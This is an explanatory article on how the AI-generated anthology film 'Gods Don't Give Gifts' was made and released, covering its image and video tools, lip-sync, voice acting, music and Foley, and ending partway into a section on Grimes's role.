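# How the AI film Gods Don't Give Gifts was produced with generative tools

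## The film, its makers and its release

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a feature-length science fiction horror anthology of four stories. It opened at a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. Its director, Zack London, is an American illustrator who publishes AI-made short films online under the name Gossip Goblin. He made the feature with Fable, an AI company whose chief executive is Edward Saatchi. According to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), every image in it came from generative AI, while London says the voices and music are human.

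### The four stories

The film is set on a declining future Earth, in a period its makers call the Second Cycle of Humanity. People can move a consciousness between bodies, they buy and sell memories, and death is no longer final. AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Gods Don't Give Gifts Gets New Trailer* (2026) outlines the four plots, which follow a scientist obsessed with humankind's next evolution, an android pursuing a single warm memory, a fighter in a rigged game, and a jaded aristocrat who wants to feel awe one last time. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) mentions a man and a mollusc fighting to the death in a metaverse (a shared virtual world), which is presumably the fighter's story.

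An ancient, all-knowing AI frames the stories, and a street preacher links them. The preacher rages against technology for overwriting people's humanity. London told CBS News that he considers the film "fairly critical" of AI and of technology in general.

Inquisitr describes an Earth heading for extinction, but London's own account is milder. In *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, on the games-industry site GamesBeat, Takahashi (2026) reports London as saying that the characters use strange tools to satisfy very primal needs, and that their bodies and minds drift apart as they do. In his account, the world bumbles on without an apocalypse or sudden collapse.

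The setting has many invented terms. Takahashi mentions a Substrate Migration Protocol, judging by its name the technique for moving minds between bodies, and its inventor, Caen Halvorith. Halvorith's niece, an aristocrat played by the musician Grimes, visits a dealer in "dreamspools" in the slums of East Cinder.

AceShowbiz, which writes its articles with AI assistance, reports that the film runs 107 minutes and is rated R, which in the United States means that viewers under 17 need an adult with them. Its October and December reports agree on both points but may well draw on the same press material.

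### London, Batchelor and Fable

London had a large following before he began working in the film's style. When The Irish Times (2024) profiled him in June 2024, he was 33 and had almost 500,000 followers. He was reluctant to call himself an artist, at least for the work that had made him known, a series of comic fantasy shorts about Fredvog, an adventurer who looks a little like Gandalf in a red gnome's hat and meets goblins, trolls and tiny civilisations. By December 2026 London had more than 1.5 million followers on Instagram and had moved from comic fantasy to science fiction.

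The closest thing to a trial run for the feature was *The Patchwright*, a 20-minute film less than a fifth as long. In *Gossip Goblin's Crazy Workflow for Building Original Worlds*, a newsletter interview with London, PJ reports that *The Patchwright* took four months to make and received more than 10 million views.

Reported total views for all of London's work range from more than 200 million, in PJ's headline, to "over a billion", according to Saatchi as quoted by Inquisitr. The counts may date from different times or cover different platforms. The first comes from an admirer and the second from the film's producer. Watching a free clip in a social media feed is also weak evidence that someone would buy a cinema ticket.

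London wrote the screenplay with Jacob Batchelor, according to AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Sci-Fi Horror Anthology 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), which doesn't describe how they divided the writing.

Fable already had a record in AI and film before the project. Inquisitr identifies it as the startup behind an AI restoration of *The Magnificent Ambersons*, Orson Welles's 1942 film, which the studio cut heavily before release. Saatchi says he held the first AI film festival in 2022. He told Takahashi that he had worked with London for quite a long time before proposing a feature, and that he proposed it because "the space has matured". Once AI tools become commodities, Saatchi expects artistic vision to be the only thing that matters in filmmaking. Fable would benefit if he is right, because it sells the work of a director with a distinctive style. His view is a reasonable guess about a market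 in which rivals can rent the same software, but it leaves out time and money, which still limit how many attempts a filmmaker can make at a shot.

Who did what is clear only in outline:

- Gossip Goblin is London's pen name, and it also serves as the name of the outfit that made the film. The film's publicity bills it as "a film by Gossip Goblin".
- Fable is the producer in gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie* (2026) and the distributor in AceShowbiz's October report.
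- Takahashi writes that Fable "helped make the movie" along with Gossip Goblin, which implies some part in the making as well as the financing or selling.

None of these descriptions settles whose staff operated the image tools.

### From the first trailer to the wide release

The first trailer came out in October 2026. AceShowbiz reported on 7 October that the film would reach cinemas on 4 December. According to reports that month, it would have a limited release in the United States and the United Kingdom on that date.

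On 5 November Fable announced that Grimes had joined the cast, and several outlets reported the news the same day. By then the trailer was playing in cinemas. Saatchi told Takahashi that it had 16 million views across platforms and was among the year's five most viewed trailers on the X account of the ticket seller Fandango. The campaign also included advertising in Times Square and screenings to qualify for the Oscars, according to gen-ai.news' *AI Movie ‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026).

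The commercial model was *Iron Lung*, a horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach, known as Markiplier, distributed himself, counting on his large online following to fill the seats. In *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, an article for the trade site TheWrap, Cheng (2026) grouped London with Fischbach, Curry Barker and Kane Parsons as YouTubers who had tried to move into cinemas. Unlike the others' films, London's advertise their use of AI. Cheng points out that critics call most AI-made content slop and that younger audiences resist even the idea of AI-generated films. London's followers have already got past that objection, but a wide release needs to attract people who have not.

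The film opened on 4 December at one Los Angeles cinema, where its run was due to end on 10 December. The release was smaller than the November reports had suggested. Takahashi had written that the film would run in US cinemas from 4 December. The Los Angeles engagement is a qualifying run, a short cinema release meant to meet the entry conditions for the Oscars, although the Academy had already ruled in November that the film could not compete as an animated feature. CBS News nonetheless called the opening the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature.

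On the same day, AceShowbiz reported a second trailer and a new release date of 22 January 2027, seven weeks later than the previous one. Inquisitr lists that as the wide release date and does not explain the change.

In the week of the Los Angeles run, the film's January locations were still partly undecided. According to its screening-request page, Gossip Goblin's *Bring Gods Don't Give Gifts to your city*, the worldwide release "begins" on 22 January, and fans can vote for their own city, one vote per email address. The votes feed a heat map of demand, and the makers promise to prioritise the cities with the most requests. Voters receive an unreleased excerpt, and a leaderboard ranks those who recruit others. Besides publicising the film, the votes could give Fable evidence of demand to show sceptical cinema owners.

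### What the tools do

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new images, video or sound on request. A common type of image model is the diffusion model. To train one, developers take a large collection of pictures, most of them captioned, and add random noise to each, like heavy static on a television screen. The program has to estimate the noise they added. After a very large number of attempts, it can do this well enough to create a picture by starting with only noise and removing a little at each step. The picture is new, though everything the program can draw on comes from its training examples.

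The user steers generation with a prompt, which is text, images or sound describing what the model should produce. At each step, the prompt moves the result towards pictures that fit the description. A prompt always leaves most of the picture unspecified. For example, "An old preacher shouting in a crowded street" doesn't specify the preacher's face or the width of the street, so the model fills in both.

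A generation is a single still or clip produced from a prompt, whether or not the filmmaker keeps it. The process starts from random noise, so the same prompt usually gives a different result each time. Filmmakers therefore tend to ask for several versions, choose one, change the wording and ask again, and much of the skill is in choosing. As a result, a film can take far more generations than it has shots.

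Video is harder because the frames have to be consistent. A face that looks plausible in every frame is useless if it changes from one to the next, so video models generally work on the frames of a clip together. The clips have typically lasted seconds rather than minutes, and the filmmaker edits them together into scenes. If the average shot lasted five seconds, for example, 107 minutes would need nearly 1,300 shots.

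With image-to-video, the filmmaker supplies a still picture and instructions, and the model produces a moving clip, usually with the still as its first frame. The filmmaker can settle the costume, light and composition in the still before asking for any movement, because a still is quicker and cheaper to redo than a clip. But if a character faces the camera in the still and turns round in the clip, the model has to generate the back of the head without a reference, and it may generate a different one in the next shot.

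## How the pictures were generated, and with which tools

The main account of how the crew built its shots is a making-of documentary, *Gods Don't Give Gifts | Behind The Scenes* (2026). *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) relays the documentary's main points from a write-up by the visual-effects news site VFXwire. The documentary covers the production in general terms and doesn't follow one character's movements from plan to finished shot. It also presents the makers' side, and they have a reason to emphasize planning because a common criticism of AI films is that they are unplanned.

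### One shot, step by step

According to the film's animation lead, Alexandru Mihai, the crew settles the camera work and the character's motive before anyone writes a prompt. By then, the crew has also prepared visual references (pictures that fix how a character, place or object should look), worked out the blocking (where the characters stand, move and look, and where the camera is), and recorded the actor's voice.

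The shot below is invented, but the order of work comes from the documentary. A street preacher stands on a crate and shouts, "You had a soul, and you sold it." As he says "sold," he points at a man in the crowd.

1. **References.** The crew gathers pictures of the preacher's face from the front and the side, his coat, the crate and the street.
2. **Blocking.** The camera is low and to the left. The accused man stands at the right edge of the picture, so the preacher has to look right and point right.
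3. **Voice.** An actor records the line. The chosen take lasts three seconds, and "sold" comes about two and a half seconds in.
4. **Prompt.** A crew member describes the movement in words and supplies the pictures.
5. **Generations.** The model returns several clips. In one, the preacher points on "soul", a second too early. In another, he points on time but looks into the camera. The crew throws both away. A third has the right glance, and the arm rises only a quarter of a second late.
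6. **Recut.** The editor keeps the third clip and trims six frames from its start, or adds a short pause to the recording before "sold".

In step 5, a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction can be enough to rule out a version, according to Popular AI. In step 6, the film's editor, Razvan Ilinca, recuts the picture or sound when the footage doesn't match the recorded voice.

A generated clip is a finished sequence of images, so the crew can't adjust one character's arm separately. If the arm rises late, they can hide the fault in the edit or generate another clip, which may fix the arm but spoil the glance. Popular AI compares this process with the making of Pixar's *Luca*, in which animators posed the characters to give an argument its gestures and expressions. In conventional computer animation like this, discarding a whole clip over a late arm would be wasteful, because the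 animator can move a few poses earlier and leave everything else alone.

Recording the voice first makes the test for a clip stricter. In a silent clip, a man can point at any moment, but once a line is recorded, he has to point on a particular word. But the recording gives the crew a performance whose timing an actor chose, and a standard for judging each clip.

London has stressed the importance of the edit. When PJ interviewed him about *The Patchwright*, his earlier 20-minute short, London asked what directing means "when everything is happening in silos", with no set where people work together. A director can write the script, draw storyboards and give notes on each shot, but much of the film's cohesion comes from the edit. PJ thinks an editor who knows how AI footage typically fails may be the most underrated person on such a team.

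London also sounded less in control in that interview than Mihai does in the documentary. He compared AI to wet clay, which you can learn to handle but which "has a mind of its own", and advised filmmakers to stay open to happy accidents. Both descriptions can be true, since a plan can settle where the preacher looks and when he points while leaving the swing of his coat to chance. If so, some of the movement on screen was kept because someone liked it, though nobody had designed it.

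### The tools London has named

CBS News established that generative AI made every image in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, but as of early December 2026, neither London nor Fable has confirmed which image or video models they used.

London was much more open about *The Patchwright*. He named four tools to PJ:

- **Midjourney**, an image generator, produced the starting pictures. London preferred version 7 to the newer 8.1, which he found too sanitised.
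- **Nano Banana**, Google's image-editing model, altered those pictures and placed characters in them. "Nano banana is just our photoshop," London said.
- **Kling**, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, produced all the animation. For London, no other model came close to its detail, fidelity and control.
- **Sync**, a lip-sync tool from Sync Labs, improved the mouth movements in some speaking scenes. It was finicky. The team had to splice picture and sound until the two almost lined up, and then let the tool extend the mouth movement a little.

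*Gossip Goblin's AI Film Gets a Theatrical Release*, by the AI software company MindStudio, presents Midjourney, Nano Banana and image-to-video as the workflow behind the cinema release. It is probably repeating what London said about the short, and it doesn't confirm which tools the feature used. MindStudio took the workflow from interviews London had given, and the details closely match PJ's, including the preference for version 7. The article acknowledges that London may have changed versions since, and it names no video model.

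Some overlap would be unsurprising. Before writing *The Patchwright*, London had made two or three episodes a week in the same fictional universe for 11 months. He had tens of thousands of Midjourney images to draw on, and profile codes, which are saved settings that steer Midjourney towards one user's taste. Moving to another image generator would mean giving up the codes. But he describes a year of work on the feature, and video models change a good deal in that time. A team that picks its tools by results could easily have switched partway through.

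The film's look isn't enough to identify which models generated the pictures. Colour grading and added grain hide much of what distinguishes one model's output from another's, and London works hard to avoid any model's default style.

### How a video model turns noise into a clip

Wan 2.1, a video model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a useful example because its code and technical report are public. Nothing links it to the film. Many commercial models work on similar principles, though they differ in detail.

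A five-second clip from Wan has 81 frames. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that makes about 224 million numbers, too many to process together. A separate network therefore compresses video before the main model works on it, dividing the height and width by eight and the number of frames by roughly four. The result is a grid of 21 by 90 by 160 cells with 16 numbers in each, about 4.8 million in all. The main model generates the clip in this compact form, called a latent, and the compression network then expands it into pixels. Each cell covers a patch of eight by eight pixels, usually across four frames, which is one reason thin cables and distant lettering tend to smear.

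To train the model, developers take a compressed real clip, *x*, and a block of random noise of the same size, *n*. They blend the two:

*z* = *t·x* + (1 − *t*)*·n*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The model receives the blend *z*, the value of *t* and a caption describing the clip. It estimates *x* − *n*, the direction from the noise to the clip, and training adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of that estimate. This method, called flow matching, is closely related to the noise estimation used in classic diffusion models.

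To make a new clip, the model follows its own estimates away from pure noise, typically for a few dozen small steps. At each step it makes one estimate with the prompt, *d*ₚ, and one without it, *d*₀, and combines them:

*d* = *d*₀ + *w*(*d*ₚ − *d*₀)

If *w* is 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. Users generally set *w* higher, often around 5, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The pictures then follow the prompt more closely, but very high values tend to make them stiff and their colours harsh.

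For image-to-video, the software adds 80 blank frames after the user's still, compresses the whole sequence and attaches the result to the noise, with a marker showing which frames are blank. The model therefore receives the still as input at every step, which steers it towards clips that begin with that picture. Another network condenses the still into a general description of its content, which guides the model much as the text does.

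Within a single clip, a face usually stays fairly stable because the model processes all the frames together. It divides the latent into 75,600 small blocks and estimates each block using all the others. Doubling a clip's length quadruples the number of pairs of blocks the model has to process, which is a large part of why clips last only seconds.

### Why faces, costumes and rooms drift

The model generates each clip separately, starting from fresh noise and keeping no record of the previous one. Only the words and pictures the filmmaker supplies again carry over from clip to clip.

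A text description preserves very little detail from one shot to the next. "A long grey coat" fits thousands of coats, so the preacher's may have six buttons in one shot and four in the next. Rooms and streets are harder to keep consistent because films constantly turn the camera round. A still of the preacher shows the wall behind him, but when the film cuts to the man he is accusing, the camera faces the other way and everything in view is new. The model will produce a plausible street, but perhaps with different lamps or in a different part of town.

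An obvious remedy is to use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. This works for a while, but small errors accumulate. If the skin has softened slightly by the end of the first clip, the second clip uses the softened skin as its reference. The last frame is also little help at most cuts in a film, because they go to a new angle.

References reduce the drift because they leave the model fewer details to generate. A picture of the coat shows how many buttons it has, and a picture of the opposite side of the street shows the lamps. Some drift remains because the model still has to redraw the coat at a new size, in new light and from a new angle.

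Kavan Cardoza, who makes an AI fantasy series, designs characters and settings with AI and uses visual reference sheets to keep them consistent, according to Creative Bloq's *AI filmmaking is a gimmick if you don't know the rules*. Cardoza also makes real masks for the characters, photographs them and reworks the photographs with AI. A real mask's design stays the same, and the filmmaker can photograph it again from whatever angle a scene needs.

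Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI* describes a simpler method. The filmmaker, Krakovsky, set her feature in 1960s Liverpool. She controlled its look with a contact sheet of reference images and one long sentence specifying the camera, the lens, the setting and a documentary style. She had to restate the period perhaps once during the whole feature.

That is impressive, but Krakovsky chose a heavily photographed place and time. A model trained on many pictures has probably learned a good deal about terraced houses and period cars. It can't have learned what the slums of East Cinder look like, because London's team made them up. An invented world needs more references for the same consistency, and someone has to make each one.

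### How London kept *The Patchwright* consistent

For *The Patchwright*, London's team did most of this work in still pictures, before animating anything. Some video tools accept several pictures of a character and handle both continuity and camera movement themselves. MindStudio explains that London avoided these tools and gave the video model a single first frame instead, to keep control of the camera. PJ writes that the team made the whole short "frame by frame", which must refer to these first frames, since Kling generated the movement. This choice probably added a few months to the work.

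The team designed the film's locations first. Because the story descends from a corporate penthouse through the air to the street, they divided this work by altitude into the penthouse, ship interior, midair city, street level and wet market. For each location, they generated a separate round of Midjourney pictures, perfected a handful of "hero shots" that set the light and tone, and then used Nano Banana to fill in the views between them. The light changes gradually on the way down, and the team extrapolated that change from a few of the hero shots.

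The team generated characters separately, making close-ups, medium shots, wide shots and rear views of each and combining them as each scene required. London didn't rely on one master sheet per character. For the shot where the Patchwright walks through the market with his back to the camera, the team used a rear view of him, a picture of the butcher, a picture of the market and a prompt. The rear view supplies the back of his head, which front views don't show.

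The hardest case was a nine-minute scene of two men in an interrogation room, almost half the running time. Nano Banana could not yet handle such changes by itself, as a later version could, so the team painted on the pictures by hand, drawing arrows, marking cables and sketching the blocking. They then gave each marked picture back to the tool with a note, for example asking to see again where a cable stuck out. They built hundreds of angles this way, one at a time. At five seconds a shot, the scene would need only 108 shots, so the team probably made far more angles than it used.

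References also helped London avoid generic design. An image model asked for an interrogation room tends to return a plain table and grey walls. The team instead made a circular room with a watching structure overhead and assembled its chairs from pictures of brutalist furniture. It also designed the Patchwright's kettle and the creature in formaldehyde on his shelf. It invented an alphabet for the signs, with a secondary script based on Burmese, rather than borrowing Japanese characters. Hardly any of the exploratory work reached the final cut.

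The documentary confirms that the crew of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* prepared visual references too. The crew has not disclosed whether it used sheets, separate views or some newer system for the feature.

### Colour, grain and resolution

London's team also settled most of the colour of *The Patchwright* before animating it. The pictures of the wet market, which London imagined as a mixture of Hong Kong and Bangkok, already had their haze and coloured light. PJ said the stills had about 90% of the final colour grade, and the rest was mostly evening out differences between shots and strengthening dull passages. Settling the colour early also helps limit drift, because the video model starts each clip from a picture that already has the right light.

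London then added film grain because AI pictures are too clean and waxy by default, and grain makes them look more like photographs of a real place. A few years ago, filmmakers used grain to hide AI artefacts instead.

He refused to use upscalers, which enlarge a picture by generating extra detail. He thought every upscaler available at the time exaggerated artefacts, oversharpened skin and smoothed away small mechanical details, which are a large part of his style.

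That rule is easier to keep for a short that people watch on their phones. Digital cinemas project at 2K (up to 2,048 by 1,080 pixels) or at 4K (four times as many pixels). If London kept to the rule for the feature, the video model had to produce pictures good enough for a cinema screen without upscaling. Or he may have found an upscaler he liked. The makers have not published the resolution of the generated clips or described any upscaling or hand correction.

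### How many attempts a shot takes

There is also no public count of how many clips the crew generated for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, or how many it kept. Another AI production, *Hell Grind*, gives an idea of the possible scale. Horror Fuel's *Watch the Trailer for the First All AI Action Fantasy Film* reports that its first 25-minute episode took 16,181 video generations and ended up with 253 shots. That is one clip kept for every 64 made, with an average shot of about six seconds.

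At *Hell Grind*'s rate, a 107-minute film would need about 69,000 generations. This is extrapolated from a different production, and the real number for London's film could be far lower or higher. *Hell Grind* used other tools, including the Seedance 2.0 video model and two models belonging to the AI company Higgsfield. If London's crew again settled each composition in a still, it may have wasted fewer clips, but it would have made many more stills, which the *Hell Grind* figure excludes. Regenerating clips until a gesture landed on a particular word would have increased the number of clips.

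High ratios also make good publicity, and Horror Fuel presents this one as proof that AI filmmaking is painstaking work. The figure shows that many clips were rejected, but a crew could discard 63 out of 64 because its plan was vague or because its standards were high.

### The limits on screen, and London's answers

Two days after the Los Angeles opening, *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) described the reviews as mixed. Mixed reviews are weak evidence of how well the image tools worked, because reviewers can dislike a film's script or ending as well as visual flaws such as waxy faces.

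MindStudio suggests that viewers of *Pomegranate*, a half-hour short that London released before the feature, look for the moments when they don't notice the AI. This informal test is a generous one from a company in the AI business, but it does identify what a feature has to do, which is hold up on a big screen for much longer than a clip in a social media feed.

In the interview about *The Patchwright*, London gave the most specific list of weaknesses: waxy surfaces, generic sets, awkward lip-sync, and upscalers that ruin fine detail. He had a workaround for each. Several, such as adding grain or replacing a default room, hide a tendency of the model without changing it, so the team has to repeat them in every film.

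London has answered the broader charge that the tools do the work by crediting the people who made the film. Inquisitr quotes him as saying that it didn't come about because "I clicked a button". The order of work in the documentary supports him, because a crew that rejects a clip over a character's glance must already have decided where the character should look.

Steven Zeitchik, an editor at The Hollywood Reporter, raised the opposing concern, telling CBS News that filmmaking is moving from a human using the tool towards "the machine driving the train". His concern is reasonable for the parts of a shot that the crew didn't specify.

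London prefers to call the method "a new form of CGI", one that makes otherwise unaffordable images possible. That is a fair description of the tools' purpose, but they differ technically from CGI in how characters are kept consistent, which gives his crew the most trouble. A conventional CGI character is a stored three-dimensional object, so it has the same face and the same number of buttons whenever the animators bring it back. A generated character exists only in pictures, so the crew has to recreate its likeness in every shot.

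## The voices, music and sound

London told CBS News that the voices and music in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* are human. The names of several voice actors and an account of the making-of documentary support his claim about the voices. His statement is the only evidence that the music is human, and his team seems to have used some AI music in *The Patchwright*.

### The claim and the names behind it

Other outlets paraphrase London's statement. Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026) reports him as saying that "the voices, music and manpower" behind the feature are human. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, describes the project as relying on "human voices, music and a crew of about 31 people", where "human" may not apply to the music. Inquisitr also states as fact that human actors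 perform all the voices, but it drew on the same CBS report and an interview in The Hollywood Reporter, so it is probably repeating London's claim without checking it independently.

In November the filmmakers made the narrower claim that Grimes's vocal performance is not AI-generated, according to AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

Besides Grimes, Popular AI names three of the voice actors, Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia, without saying which characters they play. It credits Foley artist Marian Balan with creating sound effects. It also mentions a sound engineer who worked from Romania during Grimes's session, but doesn't name the engineer or say whether the same person mixed the film.

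Popular AI, Inquisitr and bdnews24 don't name a composer. A composer could say whether any of the score began in a music generator. The makers also have a commercial reason to stress people's work on the film, since Saatchi is pitching it to sceptical cinema owners as "human-made". These points don't make London's claim about the music unlikely, but it is harder to check than the one about the voices.

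### Why the actor goes first

The crew records the voice before writing the prompt, so it knows how long the shot has to last and what the face should be doing. If the actor playing the invented preacher hisses "You had a soul, and you sold it", the preacher's face should look different than if the actor bellows it.

Actors in ordinary animation usually record first for much the same reasons. In hand-drawn films, someone traditionally goes through the recording and notes which speech sound falls on which frame, using a chart called an exposure sheet. The animator then draws the mouth to match, with the lips together for *m*, *b* and *p*, the lower lip against the teeth for *f* and *v*, and a small round opening for "oo". Computer animators pose a digital mouth in a similar way.

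Japanese studios commonly record the voices after the animation, with the actors performing to the picture. The Fleischer studio did the same for many of its Popeye cartoons in the 1930s. Jack Mercer, who voiced Popeye, ad-libbed mutterings that nobody had animated, which is why Popeye often talks without moving his mouth.

London's crew has the same kind of recording that an ordinary animator has, but they can't set a mouth frame by frame. The recording can guide the lips directly only if the video model also accepts sound.

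### Matching a mouth to a recording

The crudest method is to prompt for a man speaking, generate several clips and keep the one whose mouth movements best fit the line. This can be good enough in a wide shot, but it almost never works in a close-up of a long line, because a dozen or more mouth movements all have to match the timing of the speech.

Some video models accept a recording along with the still picture. Alibaba released one in 2025, Wan2.2-S2V, which is related to the earlier Wan 2.1. A separate network converts the speech into numbers that describe it moment by moment, and the video model uses them as it turns random noise into a clip. The lips, head and shoulders can then all move with the speech.

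A lip-sync tool instead changes the mouth in a finished clip. Wav2Lip, a research program from 2020, is a well-documented example, and some of its inventors went on to found Sync Labs, whose tool London used on *The Patchwright*. The program works through the clip in small pieces:

1. It crops the face and blanks out the lower half.
2. A network receives the upper half, another picture of the same face and about a fifth of a second of the recording.
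3. The network fills in a mouth and chin to suit the sound.
4. The program pastes the result back into the frame.

To train that network, the researchers used a second one, which they had already taught to tell matching speech from mismatched speech. The second network turns five frames of the mouth into a list of numbers, *v*, and the corresponding sound into another list, *s*. It then scores how well the two agree:

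*P* = (*v* · *s*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*s*‖)

The score, *P*, approaches 1 when the mouth movements match the sound. Training adjusts the first network to reduce −log *P*, which grows quickly as the match gets worse. The original program produced faces only 96 pixels square, far too small for a cinema close-up, but newer tools produce much sharper faces.

A lip-sync tool doesn't change the rest of the body. If the actor shouts but the generated preacher stands calmly, only the preacher's mouth will appear to shout. It therefore makes sense to choose a clip for the character's body language and gaze first, then fix the lips.

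Popular AI's short summary of how the feature was made doesn't mention a lip-sync tool, but it could easily have left one out. The crew needed Sync for a 20-minute short, so they probably used something similar for the 107-minute feature, though newer video models may have made a separate tool unnecessary. Automatic lip-sync would be compatible with London's claim, because it changes the picture and leaves the voice as the actor recorded it.

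### When the two do not fit

Viewers notice mistimed lips more readily than mistimed gestures. According to 1998 guidance for broadcasters from the International Telecommunication Union, people begin to notice a mismatch when the sound runs about 45 milliseconds ahead of the picture or 125 milliseconds behind it. At 24 frames a second, that is roughly one frame ahead or three behind. The preacher's arm can rise a quarter of a second late, or six frames, and still look natural, but viewers would notice if his lips were that late.

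Some lines are also harder to lip-sync than others. "You had a soul, and you sold it" contains no *m*, *b* or *p*, so the preacher doesn't have to close his lips. He has to close them four times in "Buy back your memories", and each missed closure would show in a close-up.

Popular AI doesn't say how Ilinca, the film's editor, fixed mismatched lines, but editors have several options:

- If the mouth is late by the same amount throughout, the editor can slide the sound a few frames.
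- If the generated man speaks more slowly than the actor, the editor can split the line at a pause and place each half separately.
- If only the end goes wrong, the film can cut to the listener while the voice continues.

Dialogue is also easier to synchronise when a character has no visible mouth. In the released clip with Grimes, her character leaves with a hulking, faceless guard, for whom this would be true if he spoke.

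Changing the sound changes the performance a little. If the editor lengthens the pause before "sold" because the arm rises late, the audience hears a pause that the actor didn't choose. Editors of live-action films make similar changes, and often build one speech out of several takes. On this film, the actor proposes the timing of a line, London can ask for another take, and Ilinca may still adjust the timing to suit a clip.

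### A recorded voice and a voice clone

A voice clone would avoid most of these recording sessions. VALL-E, which Microsoft described in 2023, was trained on 60,000 hours of English recordings and needs only three seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice. It compresses each second of speech into 75 steps of eight codes each. To make a new line, it takes the text and the codes from the short sample and generates the codes that would plausibly come next, much as a language model continues a piece of writing. A decoder then turns the new codes into sound.

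The length of a word depends on how many steps the model generates for it. The preacher's three-second line would take 225 steps, and the model's predictions would determine how many go to "soul" and how many to the silence after it. The sample supplies the sound of the actor's voice and perhaps some of the mood, but the actor never performs the new line.

The choice of which word to stress hardly matters for some lines, but it changes the meaning of the preacher's. Stressing "had" makes the line a lament for the soul, stressing the second "you" makes it an accusation against the man in the crowd, and stressing "sold", the word on which the preacher points, makes it an attack on the trade itself. The actor can choose between these readings because he knows the scene, and London can ask him to try another. A model given only the words will tend towards the most plausible reading on average.

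Newer voice generators give the user more control than this and accept instructions about emotion. A director can also generate 20 readings and choose one, much as the crew chooses among clips. This is real direction, but the director is picking from what the model generates. An actor can also surprise the director with a reading nobody thought to ask for.

The clone's main advantage is that it could produce a new line the same evening if London rewrote one after the crew had finished the shot. With a recorded voice, the crew would have to call the actor back. For Grimes's voice, Popular AI reports that the film uses the take she gave the crew.

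Software can also alter a real performance, which makes the distinction between human and synthetic voices less clear. In voice conversion, an actor speaks the line and a model changes the sound of the voice while largely preserving the stress, pace and pauses. The makers of *The Brutalist*, a 2024 drama, used Respeecher's software to correct some sounds in Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue, though many people would still call those voices human.

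Neither Popular AI nor Inquisitr reports any admission of synthetic speech or AI voice alteration in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. London's statement, at least as paraphrased, rules out a cast of voice clones more clearly than it rules out AI alteration. Distorted voices would also suit a film full of transplanted minds and mechanical bodies, and sound editors were creating them with filters and pitch changes long before generative AI.

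### Voices and music in London's earlier work

London already preferred actors when he made *The Patchwright*. According to PJ, a real voice actor speaks "every discernible line" of the short. An American former opera singer and DJ plays the Patchwright, as he did in the original shorts about the character. The team found actors for the female roles through a British casting website, and friends voiced most of the minor characters.

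The word "discernible" doesn't rule out synthetic murmuring in a crowd, though PJ doesn't report any. The interview also doesn't cover London's older Fredvog comedies. PJ writes that ElevenLabs, a popular voice generator, is fine for a filmmaker whose main limit is money, but that real actors still give a better performance.

London was more willing to use AI for music. He paid artists to score the key sections of *The Patchwright*, but PJ says AI music is now good enough "to use in spots" and that a mixture of composed music, AI music and custom sound effects holds the film together. PJ seems to be describing the short's own soundtrack, but doesn't identify any generated passage.

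If humans made all of the feature's music, London's team seems to have changed its practice. That is plausible, because a feature with a company behind it may have more money for composers than a free online short, and a fully human score helps Saatchi's pitch to cinemas. But "human music" could also include a score that a composer built around a few generated textures. A list of the musical cues and who made each one would show whether any of the music was generated.

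Music matters more than usual in a film like this because the light or movement may shift slightly at a cut between two generated clips. A piece of music that continues across 20 cuts encourages the audience to see the shots as one scene. Film composers have always helped editors in this way, but here the music also has to cover changes that a real set wouldn't produce.

### Foley and other sound effects

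A live-action shoot picks up useful incidental sound, such as footsteps, rustling clothes and the hum of a room. An image-to-video model that returns silent clips provides none of this. Some newer models generate sound with the picture, but a filmmaker who wants control over the soundtrack will usually replace much of the generated sound.

Foley fills part of the gap. A performer watches the film and makes the sounds in time with it, walking on gravel for one character and handling a leather coat for another. BlockReel's *Foley Planning* (2026), a guide for filmmakers, describes the usual process. The sound team starts from a locked picture, an edit that nobody intends to change, and lists every sound it needs on a cue sheet. It then prepares the surfaces and props and records in passes. The performer might do all of a character's footsteps in one pass and all the movements of his clothes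 in the next. The team then edits the recordings into separate tracks for the final mix.

BlockReel credits Foley with giving a film "weight, presence, and intent". Weight is a particular problem for generated characters, whose feet can slide or seem to touch the ground without pressing on it. The sound of a well-timed, heavy footstep can make such a walk more convincing, though it won't hide visible sliding.

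Locking the picture also matters more when new clips are easy to generate. If the crew replaces a shot of the preacher walking, his feet will probably land at different moments in the new shot, and the old footsteps won't match. Balan would have to perform them again, or an editor would have to move them one by one.

For *The Patchwright*, London's team made custom effects for the grime and bustle of the wet market, the clanking in the workshop and the people crossing a bridge. Balan's part in the feature shows that a person performed at least some of its effects. The rest could include library recordings or generated sounds. That wouldn't contradict London's statement to CBS News, which doesn't mention sound effects in Inquisitr's paraphrase.

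## What Grimes recorded and what was generated

Grimes recorded the voice of her character, Zayinth Alda, and generative AI produced Alda's face, body and movements. Grimes also helped design the character's mask and let the filmmakers use her likeness without payment. Most of the public details of her work come from a November report in the film trade paper Variety. Popular AI and *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie* (Dellinger, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, both relay that report.

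### The part and the clip

The film's publicity describes Alda as a "disaffected NiiroCore aristocrat" who visits a dealer of dreamspools, without explaining either term. Camp reports that London's fictional universe is called "Niiro Cradle", so NiiroCore is probably a place or institution in it. Dreamspools are presumably recorded dreams, since people in this universe already trade memories. In Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026), Tom Breihan says he stared at the description for a few minutes and could not make sense of it.

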